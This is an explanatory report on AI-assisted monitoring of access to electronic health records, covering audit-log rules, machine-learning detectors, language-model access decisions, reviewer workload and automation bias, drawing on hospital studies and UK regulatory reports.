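# Human oversight of AI-assisted access decisions over electronic health records: over-reliance, review workload and accountability

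## What is an access decision over a health record, and where does AI enter it?

An electronic health record is a hospital or clinic's file of a patient's history, test results, prescriptions and notes. Doctors, nurses, pharmacists, clerks and billing staff all use it, and in many hospitals most of them can open almost any patient's record. An *access decision* is a ruling on whether a person or a program may see a record. A hospital can make it before the record opens, by granting or refusing the request, or afterwards, by auditing what staff looked at.

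Many hospitals rely mainly on the audit. Nobody can check millions of accesses by hand, so they use an *access monitor*, software that scans the access log and flags accesses that may be improper. Each flagged access is an *alert*. Hospitals then expect a *reviewer* to confirm or override the software's output. The reviewer is usually a privacy officer, who investigates suspected misuse of records (in the UK, a member of the information governance staff), but is sometimes a manager or clinician.

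### From login to investigation

When a nurse on a medical ward logs in, often with a password and a second proof of identity, the system gives her the permissions that go with her role. NHS England advises hospitals in its *Stopping unlawful access to records guidance for IG professionals* (2026) to limit staff to the records their role requires and to withdraw permissions when people leave. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2019) point out in *To Warn or Not to Warn* that hospitals nevertheless tend to define these roles broadly.

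The nurse types a patient's name and date of birth, and the system returns a list of possible matches with their demographic details. She picks one and requests the record, and it opens. The matching is often approximate, so she may see the details of several other patients before she opens a record.

For some patients, the user first sees a *break-the-glass* prompt, a pop-up that lets them open a restricted record after stating a reason. Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville announced such a policy in 2018 for celebrities and other public figures. NHS England suggests also using the prompt for patients outside the care of the user's own team. Every user who gives a reason gets the record, so any deterrent effect comes from users knowing that someone may check.

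Everything she does then goes into the *audit log*, the automatic record of who opened which patient's record, when, and what they did. *Measuring Collaboration Through Concurrent Electronic Health Record Usage* reproduces some rows from the log of Epic, a widely used record system. Worker A saves some chart data for patient 1 at 2:14 in the morning, looks at past encounters, orders and history, and reaches the medications tab at 2:22. Those eight minutes produce six rows, each listing a worker, a patient, an action and a time. No column gives the purpose, so the rows don't show whether a night nurse was doing her job or reading about her neighbour.

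US rules protect the log from tampering but require little detail in it. Under the federal certification criterion *§170.315(d)(10) Auditing actions on health information*, record software must log actions by default, must not be able to change or delete the entries, and must detect whether anyone has altered them. An entry can show that a user opened the medication list without naming the particular drug, and the software does not have to log text copied with Windows' own copy-and-paste function.

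The access monitor has no record of why someone opened a file, so it has to rely on circumstantial evidence, and any type of access it flags can be proper. UNC Health's *Auditing Access to Electronic Medical Record* describes to staff how the software combines personnel data with activity reports to identify employees who opened the record of a co-worker, relative, neighbour or VIP. NHS England's longer list of possible flags includes looking up one's own record, the record of a patient who has died, a record inactive for over a year, or several people with the same surname.

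UNC Health's privacy office follows up every alert to find out whether the access had a work-related purpose, with help from the employee's supervisor and the personnel department where necessary. If it did, the matter ends; otherwise, the hospital's sanctions policy applies. English hospitals spread this work more widely. Information governance staff help assess whether the access was unlawful, technical teams supply the logs, and line managers lead any disciplinary process.

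An alert can also reach the employee directly. In the trial reported in *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees' Unauthorized Access*, a large academic medical center's monitor flagged accesses by 444 employees in the first seven months of 2018. The center randomly chose 219 of them and emailed each one on the night of the flagged access. It told them that they had opened a record without a known work-related purpose and that unauthorized access was a privacy violation.

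### Why hospitals grant wide access and check later

Hospitals cannot simply limit staff to the records of their own patients, because they cannot reliably tell in advance which patients those will be. Menon, Jiang and colleagues (2013), in *Detecting inappropriate access to electronic health records using collaborative filtering*, attribute this to emergency teams that form without warning, staff who move between sites, trainees, and job titles that keep changing. A fixed rule may therefore lock out a doctor who starts covering a ward after the rule is written. In a crisis, according to the Norwegian doctoral thesis *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems*, availability of information takes precedence over privacy, and clinicians need some way around the controls.

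In *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, Rostad and Edsberg (2006) examined the logs of a hospital that restricted access by role but let staff override the restriction, a mechanism known as break-the-glass. Staff used the override so often and so widely that Rostad and Edsberg could no longer regard it as an exception. This weakens break-the-glass as a warning sign, because a privacy officer can infer very little from an override when staff use it routinely in ordinary work.

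A doctor who cannot open a record complains within minutes, but a patient may never learn that a stranger has read their record. A hospital that responds to the complaints it receives will therefore gradually loosen access, whatever its confidentiality policy.

The harm to privacy has been especially visible in the UK in 2026. SC Media's *NHS staff warned of jail time for unauthorized patient data access* (2026) reports that 11 staff lost their jobs and 14 received warnings for looking up records connected with the Nottingham knife attacks, and that about 40 staff at a Cambridgeshire hospital opened a seriously injured child's record without proper justification. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, assessed over 300 reports of unauthorised access from the health sector between January and mid-October and wrote to more than 200 health leaders about the problem in November, according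 to its *UK health sector warned to tackle medical record snooping* (2026).

Those are only the cases that organisations found and reported. Information governance staff told the National Data Guardian, England's official adviser on patient confidentiality, that incidents often come to light only because a patient complains or a colleague notices something. She concludes in *The difficult reality of inappropriate access to health and care records* (2026) that the true scale remains unknown. She also fears that patients who lose confidence will hold back details that staff need to treat them safely. If she is right, wide access also harms care, though less visibly than a locked record does in an emergency.

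Blocking particular people in advance would address some of this, but is not always possible. In an answer published in Parallel Parliament's *Medical Records*, the UK government acknowledged that there was no way to block named individuals from their own family members' records, and pointed to the audit instead.

### Three roles for AI

*Flagging past accesses* is the most familiar role. The monitor may apply fixed rules, such as "same surname", or use a statistical model trained on earlier cases. Menon and colleagues trained such a model on accesses that security experts had already marked as violations or as safe. Either way, someone has already read the record by the time a reviewer sees the alert. The reviewer can punish or warn that person and inform the patient, and usually has days to decide.

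*Recommending that a request be granted or refused* brings the model in before the record is opened. Menon and colleagues gave this as a goal, since a model that can classify requests could help a hospital block improper ones in advance. However, their hospital data consisted of accesses that had already happened. A second dataset, from Amazon, was closer to the task, with about a million rulings on whether an employee might open a company file. It shows that a model can learn from such rulings, but delaying or refusing access to a company file does not hold up a patient's treatment.

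Yan and colleagues propose something in between. When a request looks suspicious, their system can warn the user that the access may be investigated and ask whether she wants to proceed. She decides, and an auditor later examines some of the alerts. A warning can also deter a clinician who has a good reason for access, and they count this against the system when they calculate its value.

When AI *opens records itself*, its own access needs judging. A program that drafts a discharge letter has to read the notes first. It has no personal motive to snoop, but it can read more of the record than the letter requires, or read the wrong patient's. The hospital also has to decide whether the log's column for the worker's identity names the program or the clinician who started it.

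None of these roles covers the case in which an employee gives patient data to an AI tool. Diaz (2026), in *Johns Hopkins alerts 3,182 patients after worker uploads data to unapproved AI*, reported such an incident in October. A person made the bad access decision, and the AI tool only received the data.

### Four ways to be wrong

Software that judges access to health records can make four kinds of error, because it can be too strict or too lax, either before or after someone opens the record.

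| | Too strict | Too lax |
|---|---|---|
| **After the access (audit)** | *A proper access flagged.* A nurse treats a patient who happens to live on her street, and the monitor reports her for looking up a neighbour. | *A snooper missed.* A clerk reads the record of her ex-husband's new partner. They share no surname, address or employer, and no alert appears. |
| **Before the access (request)** | *A needed access refused.* An emergency doctor asks for an unconscious patient's allergies, and the system turns him down because he is not on the patient's care team. | *A record wrongly released.* A program approves a request from a man who describes himself as the patient's carer, and sends him the file. |

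Flagging a proper access takes up an investigator's time and puts an innocent employee under suspicion. Doctors in England were worried enough about this that the British Medical Association asked NHS England to clarify its July guidance. Pye (2026), in *Doctors given new guidance on how to lawfully access health records*, reported that the version that followed in August gives examples of both lawful and unlawful look-ups.

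Undetected snooping harms the patient, possibly for a long time. *Investigation into NHS staff over access to teenager's records* (Dean, 2026) describes a Bristol case in which at least five staff may have opened a teenager's records since his death in 2016. Two nurses and a nursing student were under formal investigation in September 2026, and nobody had yet established wrongdoing. If the suspicions are correct and some of the look-ups are old, those look-ups went unnoticed for years even though access to a dead patient's record is a standard warning sign.

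Refusing access to a health record can harm the patient within minutes. If the hospital wrongly releases a record, it cannot undo the disclosure once the recipient has read it.

### What the reviewer adds

How much a reviewer can trust an alert depends on its *positive predictive value*, the share of alerts that turn out to be real violations:

positive predictive value = alerts that are real violations ÷ all alerts

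Positive predictive value can be low even for a good monitor, because most accesses are proper. In an invented example, 100 of 100,000 accesses are improper, and a monitor catches 90 of them but wrongly flags 1% of the proper ones. This produces 999 false alarms, so only 90 of the reviewer's 1,089 alerts are real, a positive predictive value of about 8%. Yan and colleagues, whose hospital data held more than 26,000 alerts, also describe most alerts in practice as false. Positive predictive value does not account for the ten violations the monitor missed.

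*Automation bias* means following a system's output instead of checking for oneself. It takes two forms. A reviewer can act on wrong advice, as when the monitor rates the neighbour's nurse as highly suspicious and the privacy officer writes her up without asking the ward who was on shift. A reviewer can also miss what the system missed, as when no alert appears for the clerk and the officer assumes nothing happened, despite a colleague's complaint on the desk. A missed violation is not automation bias if the officer never had time to look beyond the alerts, since the hospital gave her no other way to find out.

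This is why the reviewer's place in the process matters as much as her alertness. A reviewer who *approves each decision* sees every output before it takes effect, and can in principle correct both wrongly granted and wrongly refused access. One who *handles exceptions* sees only the cases the software passes on, and the other decisions take effect without her review. One who *audits samples* checks some decisions afterward to learn how often they are wrong.

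The same person can hold two of these positions at once. UNC Health's privacy office rules on every alert, but it handles only the exceptions among all accesses, because an access that triggers no alert never reaches it. Sampling could find the violations the monitor missed only if the sample included unflagged accesses, and even then it would find them slowly. In the invented example, there are ten violations among nearly 99,000 unflagged accesses. A privacy officer who checked 1,000 of those accesses at random would find no violations about nine times in ten.

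Most experiments on over-reliance concern diagnosis rather than access decisions. Typically, a clinician looks at a scan or case description, receives a model's advice, which the researchers have sometimes deliberately made wrong, and gives a verdict on every case. These experiments can show that trained professionals defer to bad advice, but they are weaker evidence of how often privacy officers will do so. A radiologist can examine the image itself, while a privacy officer has a few rows of a log and must call the ward to learn why someone opened the record. That call could protect the officer from the software's mistakes if she has time to make it.

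## How does software judge whether an access was proper, and how often is it wrong?

The audit log doesn't record the purpose of an access, so monitoring software has to infer it from other data. The oldest programs look for a personal connection between the employee and the patient. Later ones look for a clinical reason or learn from cases that privacy officers have already decided. Most of the evidence on these methods comes from hospital access logs, though some of these logs are artificial. The newest approach uses a large language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, to judge whether each request is proper. Two recent tests of this approach used phone permissions and homework, so their results apply only partly to hospitals.

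### Rules that compare employee and patient

For each access, a rule-based monitor such as UNC Health's compares the employee's details with the patient's and produces an alert if it finds a match. A shared surname suggests a relative, and a shared address suggests a member of the same household. A neighbour rule also matches addresses that are on the same street or a short distance apart. If the patient also works at the hospital, the monitor can check whether the two work in the same department.

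Hospitals like such rules because they can be set up without past cases, and because a privacy officer can explain an alert to the employee in one sentence. But matching surnames is a crude test of kinship, since it flags unrelated people named Smith and misses a sister who changed her name when she married. According to Hedda's thesis, *Flagging and Ranking Suspicious Accesses in Electronic Health Record Systems*, rule-based auditing was widely used before anyone had evaluated it empirically.

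In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Auditing Rules for Electronic Health Record Systems*, Hedda and colleagues (2018) used a week of data from a large record system, about 8 million accesses, to measure how often high-risk flags came up and how many of the flagged accesses had an ordinary clinical explanation.

Certain flags came up more often than theory predicted. As a simple example of such a prediction, suppose 1% of staff and 1% of patients are called Smith. If names had no bearing on who opened whose record, a Smith would open another Smith's record once in 10,000 accesses. A higher rate could mean that staff look up their relatives, but it could also mean that the hospital employs and treats people from the same few towns, where many families share a name.

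Five simple reasons explained between 16% and 43% of the flagged accesses. If all of those accesses were proper, at least that share of the alerts were false alarms, so the positive predictive value was at most 57% to 84%. The real value could be far lower, because an access without a recorded reason may still be proper. For example, a doctor who gives a colleague an informal second opinion may leave no record of it in the appointment system.

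### Looking for a reason instead

Hedda and colleagues used clinical reasons to test the rules. An auditing system can also use such reasons to clear accesses, which is called explanation-based auditing. The system searches the hospital's data for a connection between the employee's work and the patient. If a patient has an appointment with Dr Lee on Tuesday and Dr Lee opens the record that day, the appointment explains the access. The connection can involve more steps, as when a nurse opens the record and the data show that she works in Dr Lee's clinic.

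Fabbri and Lefevre (2013) extended the search for explanations to the patient's diagnoses in *Explaining accesses to electronic medical records using diagnosis information*. For instance, a diagnosis of breast cancer could explain why an oncology pharmacist opened a record even though the pharmacist is not listed on any appointment. The system filters out every access it can explain, and the compliance officer reviews the rest.

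This changes which mistakes are likely. Gaps in the data now cause false alarms. If a ward doesn't record a last-minute shift swap, the nurse who covered the shift has no recorded reason to open her patients' files. Improper accesses that the software misses are harder to notice. If a nurse's ex-husband has an appointment at her clinic, she has a recorded reason to open his file, whatever her real purpose, and the officer never sees the access. A valid reason for opening a record also doesn't justify reading everything in it. A clinician may open a chart to check a blood pressure and go on to read ten years of psychiatric notes.

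It is unclear how often explanation-based auditing clears an access that was a violation. Menon and colleagues object that studies of an early version, and of several related methods, did not use labelled accesses from a real hospital and therefore reported no accuracy for detecting violations. A hospital can easily count the accesses such a system clears, but to find out how many of them were violations, someone would have to investigate a sample.

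### Learning from privacy officers' verdicts

Supervised learning trains software on accesses that someone has already judged proper or improper. Boxwala and colleagues (2011, *Journal of the American Medical Informatics Association*) used 26 features to describe accesses from two months of logs, and privacy officers labelled a selection of those accesses. Typical features in such studies are whether the user is a physician, whether the patient visited a clinic that week, and whether the user and patient share a surname.

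Logistic regression, a standard method, gives each feature a weight, adds up the weights that apply to an access, and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. During training, the software adjusts the weights until accesses labelled as violations tend to score high and the others low. A shared surname might raise the score and a recent clinic visit lower it, so the model, unlike a fixed rule, can weigh one sign against another.

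In *Anomaly and signature filtering improve classifier performance for detection of suspicious access to EHRs*, Kim and colleagues (2011) added two filters. One groups similar accesses so that odd ones stand out, and the other applies rules for patterns known to be suspicious.

Menon and colleagues then borrowed a technique from online shops. Collaborative filtering predicts how a customer will rate a film from the past ratings of many customers, without needing a description of the film. Here the customer becomes the employee, the film becomes the patient, and the rating becomes the likelihood of a violation. The score of an access *a* by user *u* to the record of patient *p* is

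score = f(w·φ(a) + α_u·β_p + γ_u + δ_p + μ)

The first term, w·φ(a), is the same weighted sum of features that logistic regression uses. The numbers in α_u and β_p are "latent" features, which nobody defines in advance. The software learns them from past cases so that their product is high for risky pairings of user and patient. The term γ_u measures how prone the user is to violations in general, δ_p measures how often the patient is a target, and μ sets the overall level. The function f turns the total into a score. If staff have misused a celebrity's record before, that patient has a high δ_p, which raises the score of the next person to open the record, even if no feature looks unusual.

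New patients arrive every day with no history to learn from, so the method sorts users and patients into groups and starts each newcomer with the group's values. A new cardiologist, for example, starts with the profile of cardiologists.

The team tested the method on logs from two Boston hospitals, which recorded 34.1 million accesses over six months of 2009. Security experts had labelled 1,504 of them, judging about one in eight of those to be violations. The main measure was the *area under the ROC curve*, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen violation a higher score than a randomly chosen proper access. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Logistic regression reached 0.97 and collaborative filtering 0.99. Despite this small gap, when both models were set to catch nearly every violation, collaborative filtering wrongly flagged less than a quarter as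 many proper accesses as logistic regression did.

The choice among the standard methods mattered less. *Securing electronic health records against insider threats* (Hurst et al., 2022) recommends a support vector machine, which finds the boundary that best separates two classes. On the Boston data, this method scored almost exactly the same as logistic regression.

These figures measure how well a model ranks accesses, not what share of its alerts would be real in a full log, where violations are much rarer than one in eight. Results were also worse on Amazon's file-access rulings, where logistic regression fell to 0.77 and the best version of collaborative filtering reached 0.92. Even that version did poorly when it had to make decisions at the standard cut-off, where the geometric mean of its success rates on granted and refused requests was only 0.50. If it approved nearly all the requests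 Amazon had granted, it rejected only about a quarter of those Amazon had refused. A hospital that let such a model grant access to records would release many that it should have withheld.

There is some evidence that models of this kind find real misconduct. Towards the end of the study by Boxwala and colleagues, the hospital system investigated accesses that the model had flagged. One employee faced dismissal, and others received warnings and retraining. Some staff did not know that hospital policy forbade them to open a family member's record. These findings are useful to a hospital, but they don't give an error rate.

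The security officers were more interested in a chart of which groups of staff posed a risk to which groups of patients than in the accuracy gained from collaborative filtering. The chart showed, for example, that staff who opened more than 200 records a day were likely to be acting improperly when they opened the record of a patient who had died over a year earlier.

### When the officers' verdict is the answer key

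All the accuracy figures from Boston measure agreement with the people who labelled the data. Those people judged fewer than one access in 10,000, because judging each one required phone calls, emails, an interview with the suspect's supervisor and searches in several computer systems. An officer can rarely investigate more than a few hundred cases in a review period.

With so little time, the officers chose conspicuous cases. Menon and colleagues found that the officers had picked out suspicious employees and then sampled those employees' accesses. As a result, every one of the 313 users in the labelled data had either only violations or only proper accesses. Real snoopers rarely have only violations. A nurse who looks up her neighbour on Monday will open dozens of other records for good reasons in the same week, and a monitor has to distinguish the improper access from the proper ones.

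This would have made the test far too easy, because a model given the users' identities could memorise who was guilty and appear almost perfect. The team therefore removed the individual identities and kept only the groups. They regard this as a handicap for their method, since a hospital using it would have the names. That is a fair point, but there were only about five labelled accesses per user, and a user's job and other traits can still partly identify her when some of her accesses are in the training data and others in the test data. The score of 0.99 may therefore overstate how well the model would judge staff it had no data on, or separate one employee's proper accesses from her improper ones.

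The model can also learn the officers' blind spots, and a larger sample of the same kind would not fix that. Suppose that 100 accesses in a log are violations. Sixty involve relatives, neighbours or celebrities, and the officers recognise all of them. The other 40 involve former partners and their new families, and the officers pass them as proper because no data connect the user to the patient. A model that copies the officers perfectly will score 100% against their labels but miss 40% of the violations. A better model that also flagged those 40 accesses would score lower, because the test would count them as false alarms.

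The bias can also run the other way. If officers tend to distrust agency nurses who move between wards, a model trained on their verdicts will flag those nurses. Each time an officer confirms such an alert, the model will seem right, even though both could be wrong.

Menon and colleagues suggest letting the model select the cases officers label next, based on which verdicts would improve the model most. This would save labour, but if the model selects only accesses with high or borderline scores, officers will never label improper accesses that score close to zero, such as the clerk reading about her ex-husband's new partner. A second officer could catch careless verdicts, but not mistakes that both officers would make. To find those, a hospital needs evidence that doesn't originate with the monitor or an officer's hunches, such as patients' complaints, admissions by staff, or investigations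 of randomly selected accesses.

### Invented logs

Researchers can avoid the problem by inventing the access log, since they then decide which accesses are improper. Iqbal, Raoof and colleagues (2026) did this in *Enhancing healthcare information security through VAE-driven anomaly detection in EHR access patterns*, using a *variational autoencoder*, a neural network that compresses each access into a short list of numbers (32 in this case) and then tries to rebuild the original from them. Most of the training examples are ordinary, so the network rebuilds ordinary accesses well and unusual ones badly. The size of the error is the suspicion score, so the method doesn't need privacy officers' verdicts for training.

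It caught 94% of the anomalies, and 92% of its alerts were correct, but the log was entirely synthetic. The team generated 2,000 entries for 50 fictitious users and made 5% of the entries anomalous by moving the user to an unusual department or raising the number of records opened. They then expanded the data to 10,500 entries, mostly by adding variants with times shifted by up to ten minutes and record counts by up to three, and added 500 more extreme anomalies. Unless they kept all variants of an entry in the same set when they split the data for training and testing, some test cases were near-copies of training cases.

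The synthetic log also lacks the information that matters most for detecting snooping. Each entry gives the time, user, role, department, action and number of records opened, but nothing about the patient. A clerk who opens one neighbour's record from her usual desk would look ordinary. One sample entry marked as anomalous shows a neurology doctor viewing eight records at 7:23 in the morning, but on a real ward that doctor could be preparing for rounds. The study therefore shows that the network can find the oddities its designers planted. Iqbal and colleagues note that tests on real audit logs are rare.

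Scores on simulated logs also depend heavily on what the software has to find. The mapping review *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* covered 18 studies and then tested common methods on simulated hospital logs. The best positive predictive value was about 66% for anomalies in general, while two methods reached 100% for accesses simulated as malicious.

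### Language models that rule on requests

A language model can read a request in ordinary words and explain its decision, which makes it attractive for deciding access before a record is opened. In *LLMAC*, Zisad (2026) trained Mistral 7B, a small language model, to apply seven policies of an imaginary homework system. One policy lets a user review a piece of homework only if its author has submitted it, nobody has graded it, it has fewer than three reviews, and the user has neither written nor already reviewed it. On synthetic requests, the model decided correctly 98.5% of the time, compared with 14.5% for conventional role-based access control.

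But an ordinary program had computed the right answers from the seven policies, so that program would have scored 100%. Role-based control scored low mainly because a role doesn't indicate how many reviews a piece of homework has. If a hospital can write a rule exactly and has the facts to apply it, it can use normal code and avoid the errors. The difficult hospital cases are those where the data don't include the purpose of the access, and LLMAC had none of these.

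The model's explanations weren't always helpful either. In one example, it refused a submission on the grounds that the homework had already been submitted or the user was not its author. A reviewer could not tell which was true.

For *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?*, Groschupp, Lain and colleagues (2025) asked 307 smartphone users in the US and UK to write a short *privacy statement* describing how freely they share personal information. The participants then made 14,682 decisions about whether various apps should have access to their camera, contacts, location and other data. Some requests came with a scenario, such as pressing a button to call a driver.

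The team first gave the same 111 requests to six language models without the privacy statements, and compared each model's answers with those of the majority of participants. Six of the requests were clearly unwarranted, because access would bring no apparent benefit or had nothing to do with what the app was doing, and the team had decided in advance that these should be denied.

| | Agreement with the majority, all requests | Unwarranted requests refused, out of 6 |
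|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 86% | 6 |
| Grok 3 | 85% | 3 |
| Mistral Medium 3 | 84% | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 80% | 5 |
| GPT-5 | 78% | 6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 75% | 3 |
| *Majority of participants* | – | 4 |

Six requests are too few to rank the models by safety, but they illustrate the labelling problem. Grok 3 agreed with the majority more often than GPT-5 did, but it allowed half of the unwarranted requests, while GPT-5 refused them all. The participants would have allowed two. A developer who chose a model by its agreement with people would therefore have preferred Grok 3.

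Agreement with the majority also hides how much individuals differ. Mistral matched one participant's choices only 27% of the time. The team therefore gave GPT-4o and Mistral each person's privacy statement and ran them again. Average agreement with individuals rose only from about 67% to 70%, though one participant's agreement rose by 55 percentage points and another's fell by 33. Some of the largest drops were for people whose statements contradicted their own choices.

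Participants then saw some of GPT-4o's personalised decisions and its reasons for them. In 611 cases, the model had allowed what the participant had denied, or the reverse. After reading the reasons, participants preferred the model's choice in 49% of these cases, still disagreed in 42%, and were unsure in the rest. They switched to the model's choice more often when it was stricter than their own (about 60%) than when it was more lenient (27%).

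A well-written reason can persuade someone of a wrong answer, so people's changes of mind do not establish that the model was right in about half of its disagreements with them. Groschupp and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate correctness from persuasiveness. Their overall estimate, that the model succeeds on 79% to 99% of requests depending on the type, counts many of these changes of mind as successes. Requests with an answer fixed in advance give better evidence of the model's accuracy. In 518 cases where the person and the model differed on such a request, the model gave the expected answer 86% of the time.

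The change of mind is a reason for hospitals to be careful about how they collect labels. If a privacy officer reads the model's reasoning before giving a verdict, the verdict is no longer an independent check on the model. The officer would have to judge first and see the model's answer afterwards, as the participants did when they made their initial choices.

These percentages don't carry over to hospitals. A phone user can share her own data as freely as she likes, but a hospital has to decide whether an employee needs a record for her work. The models' training data also included a good deal about popular apps, but not who is covering a ward tonight. Groschupp and colleagues expect weaker performance in specialised settings because models lack this kind of information. All six models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may reason better, but they still can't work out tonight's rota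 from a request that doesn't mention it.

The trade-off between wrongly allowing access and wrongly refusing it does carry over to health records. A model can attach a confidence level to each decision and pass the uncertain ones to a person. When the team let GPT-4o allow access only at 100% confidence and deny it at 50% or more, it decided 64% of requests by itself and never allowed something the person had denied. However, 30% of its decisions were refusals of access the person would have granted. Such refusals are a nuisance on a phone, but in an emergency department they would be dangerous, and staff would soon demand a way to bypass them.

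A hospital also cannot assume that a model's confidence level is informative. GPT-4o tended to be more confident when more participants agreed with its answer. GPT-4.1 matched the majority more often, but its confidence was nearly always close to certainty and was unrelated to how many participants agreed. A hospital would have to check whether its own model's confidence tracks agreement before using it to decide which requests a reviewer sees.

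Some models also granted unwarranted requests because the justification sounded plausible, for example letting a booking app have the user's location because booking is a location-based service. The study assumed that no app was trying to trick the model, but a snooper who has to type a reason at a break-the-glass prompt has an incentive to make one up. The model could check that reason against appointments and rotas, as explanation-based auditing does, but it would then face the same gaps in the data.

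## How much review work do access alerts create?

Review work depends on how many accesses a hospital logs, how many the monitor flags, and how long a reviewer spends on each alert. Researchers have published counts of accesses and alerts at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, all from 2017. Figures for the time per alert are much harder to find. Most research on how people cope with frequent alerts concerns doctors and nurses who receive clinical warnings, so it applies only partly to privacy officers.

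### Two counts from one hospital

*Get Your Workload in Order* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2018) reports about 1.8 million accesses and more than 30,000 alerts at Vanderbilt on any workday. *To Warn or Not to Warn* (Yan and colleagues, 2019) reports about 192,000 accesses a day at the same hospital, and its daily averages for seven types of alert add up to about 460.

Much of the difference comes from what counts as one access. A nurse who returns to a patient's chart throughout her shift creates many log entries. The 2018 paper used 48.6 million entries from 28 workdays, and 79.5% of them were repeats, in which an employee reopened a record they had already opened that day. Without the repeats, there were about 355,600 employee-patient pairs and about 421 alerts a day.

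Repeated alerts probably explain only part of the fall from 30,000 alerts to 421. The log held about five entries for every pair, so if alerts repeat as often as other accesses, about 6,000 should have remained. The choice of rules may explain the rest, because the analysis covered only four: a shared surname, a shared department, a shared address, and homes within half a mile of each other. A hospital that also flags access to the records of VIPs or dead patients will get more alerts from the same log.

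| Vanderbilt, workdays in 2017 | 2018 paper | 2019 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Days of logs analysed | 28 | 56 |
| All accesses a day | about 1.8 million | – |
| Alerts a day from all accesses | over 30,000 | – |
| Employee–patient pairs a day | about 355,600 | about 192,000 |
| Alerts a day from those pairs, four rules | about 421 | about 461 |

Neither paper explains why one found almost twice as many pairs a day as the other, but a few abnormally busy days may have pulled up the 2018 paper's average. The standard deviation of its daily totals, a measure of how far a typical day lies from the average, was about 195,000, compared with 9,000 in the 2019 paper. The two papers' alert counts are close, so the extra accesses set off few alerts. The figure of 192,000 is probably the better guide to an ordinary day.

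The weakest grounds for suspicion produced most of the alerts. In the 2019 data, 197 alerts a day were based on a shared surname alone and 140 on living nearby alone. Only 43 accesses a day matched on surname, address and distance together, the pattern one would expect when an employee looks up a member of their household.

If each alert took five minutes to review, 461 alerts would take 38 hours, or a full working day for about five people. The researchers assumed that the hospital had far less time. They tested *review budgets* (the number of alerts that staff can investigate in a given period) of 10 to 100 alerts a day in 2018 and 30 to 70 a day in 2019. A budget of 100 covers only about a quarter of the alerts, but the 2018 paper describes such coverage as quite high in practice.

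Other monitors produce very different volumes. The medical center that tested warning emails flagged 444 employees in seven months, or about two a day. The numbers are not directly comparable, because that trial counted people rather than alerts and its monitor flagged staff outside the patient's care team who had no permission to open the record. A hospital cannot estimate its own workload from another hospital's without knowing which rules the monitor applies and whether it counts repeats.

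### Why rare violations mean so much checking

In an invented example, a monitor makes few mistakes but violations are very rare. Of a hospital's 192,000 daily accesses, 20 are improper. The monitor catches 90% of the improper accesses and wrongly flags 1% of the proper ones.

real violations flagged = 90% of 20 = 18

false alarms = 1% of 191,980 ≈ 1,920

positive predictive value = 18 ÷ 1,938 ≈ 0.9%

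review time = 1,938 × 5 minutes ≈ 160 hours a day

The hospital would need about 20 full-time reviewers. Each would review 96 alerts in an eight-hour day and find slightly less than one violation on average.

In the earlier example of 100,000 accesses, the error rates were the same, but one access in 1,000 was improper, compared with one in 9,600 here. The positive predictive value in that example was about 8%.

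A monitor that caught all 20 violations would barely help the reviewers, since the positive predictive value would rise only to 1.0%. Reducing false alarms makes far more difference:

| Proper accesses wrongly flagged | False alarms a day | Positive predictive value | Review time a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,920 | 0.9% | 160 hours |
| 0.1% | 192 | 9% | 17 hours |
| 0.01% | 19 | 48% | 3 hours |

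Vanderbilt's four rules flagged about 0.24% of accesses in the 2019 data, so they would fall between the first two rows. If they also caught 18 violations a day, about 4% of their alerts would be real, but nobody has shown that they catch that many. Yan and colleagues say the false alarms occur because hospitals cannot define and recognise complicated, changing patterns of work.

The figure of 20 violations a day is a guess, though the ICO's *Curiosity is not an excuse* (2026) describes inappropriate access as rare. If the hospital in the example had 200 violations a day, the positive predictive value would rise to about 9%. Review time would hardly change, rising from about 160 hours to 175, because reviewers would still spend nearly all of it on false alarms. A hospital can therefore forecast review time reasonably well without knowing how common snooping is, but it would need to know that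 to forecast how much of the time will be useful.

Five minutes per alert is also an assumption, and probably too low. Both Vanderbilt papers count checking any alert as one unit of work, whatever its type, which makes strategies easier to compare but doesn't show how many hours the checks take. A reviewer may clear a shared-surname alert in a minute if the appointment system shows that the employee works in the patient's clinic. If it shows nothing, she has to start on phone calls and interviews. If one alert in ten took an hour and the rest still took five minutes, the total would rise from 160 hours to about 340.

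### What staff in England report

The National Data Guardian's *Understanding inappropriate access to health and care records by staff*, published on 30 November 2026, offers direct evidence from people who do this work. Her team held interviews and workshops with information governance staff and Caldicott Guardians, the senior people responsible for protecting patient confidentiality in their organisations. The 16-page report groups what they described into nine themes. She intended it to improve understanding of the problem and deliberately made no recommendations.

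Contributors often raised a shortage of resources. Some organisations have monitoring software that flags suspicious activity, but checking its alerts takes considerable time and expertise, and staff do not always have the capacity. This helps to explain why organisations so often detect violations only after a patient complains or a colleague becomes suspicious. In the invented example, a team that checked 50 of the 1,938 alerts at random each day would find about one of the 40 violations that staff committed every two days. Prioritising the alerts sensibly should find more violations than choosing them at random.

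The National Data Guardian also found that information governance and human resources teams commonly have different priorities when they handle a breach. They work within different frameworks and face different pressures, which contributors said affects how organisations manage incidents. For example, if a nurse looks up her adult son's blood results because she is worried about him, the information governance officer may see a clear breach of confidentiality, while human resources may see a frightened parent with a clean record. The two teams then have to agree on what she did and how serious it was, and a calculation based on five minutes per alert does not include that time.

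Such cases are one reason she sees inappropriate access as a systemic problem involving behaviour, workplace culture and technology, rather than the fault of a few bad employees. She doubts that a single response would suit cases driven by curiosity, concern and malice alike. Her interest began when a victim of a malicious breach contacted her some years ago. As she understood the case, the organisation's first response was well short of adequate for the harm done. Spending several hours on one such case may do more good than spending them clearing surname matches, but clearing matches would look more productive if reviewers' work were measured by the number of alerts closed.

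Interviews and workshops can establish that some organisations lack the time to check alerts, but not how many have this problem or what proportion of alerts staff leave unread. People who manage a stretched service also have an interest in saying so. Still, their account agrees with the 2018 Vanderbilt paper, which found that the hospital had far more alerts than its privacy officials could handle.

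The shortage matters more since November, when the UK regulator, the ICO, wrote to health leaders asking for their personal assurance that measures to prevent and detect snooping were in place and working effectively. To give that assurance honestly, a chief executive whose hospital has bought a monitor would still need to know how many alerts it produced, how many of them staff investigated, and how long the rest had been waiting.

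### What a stream of alerts does to attention

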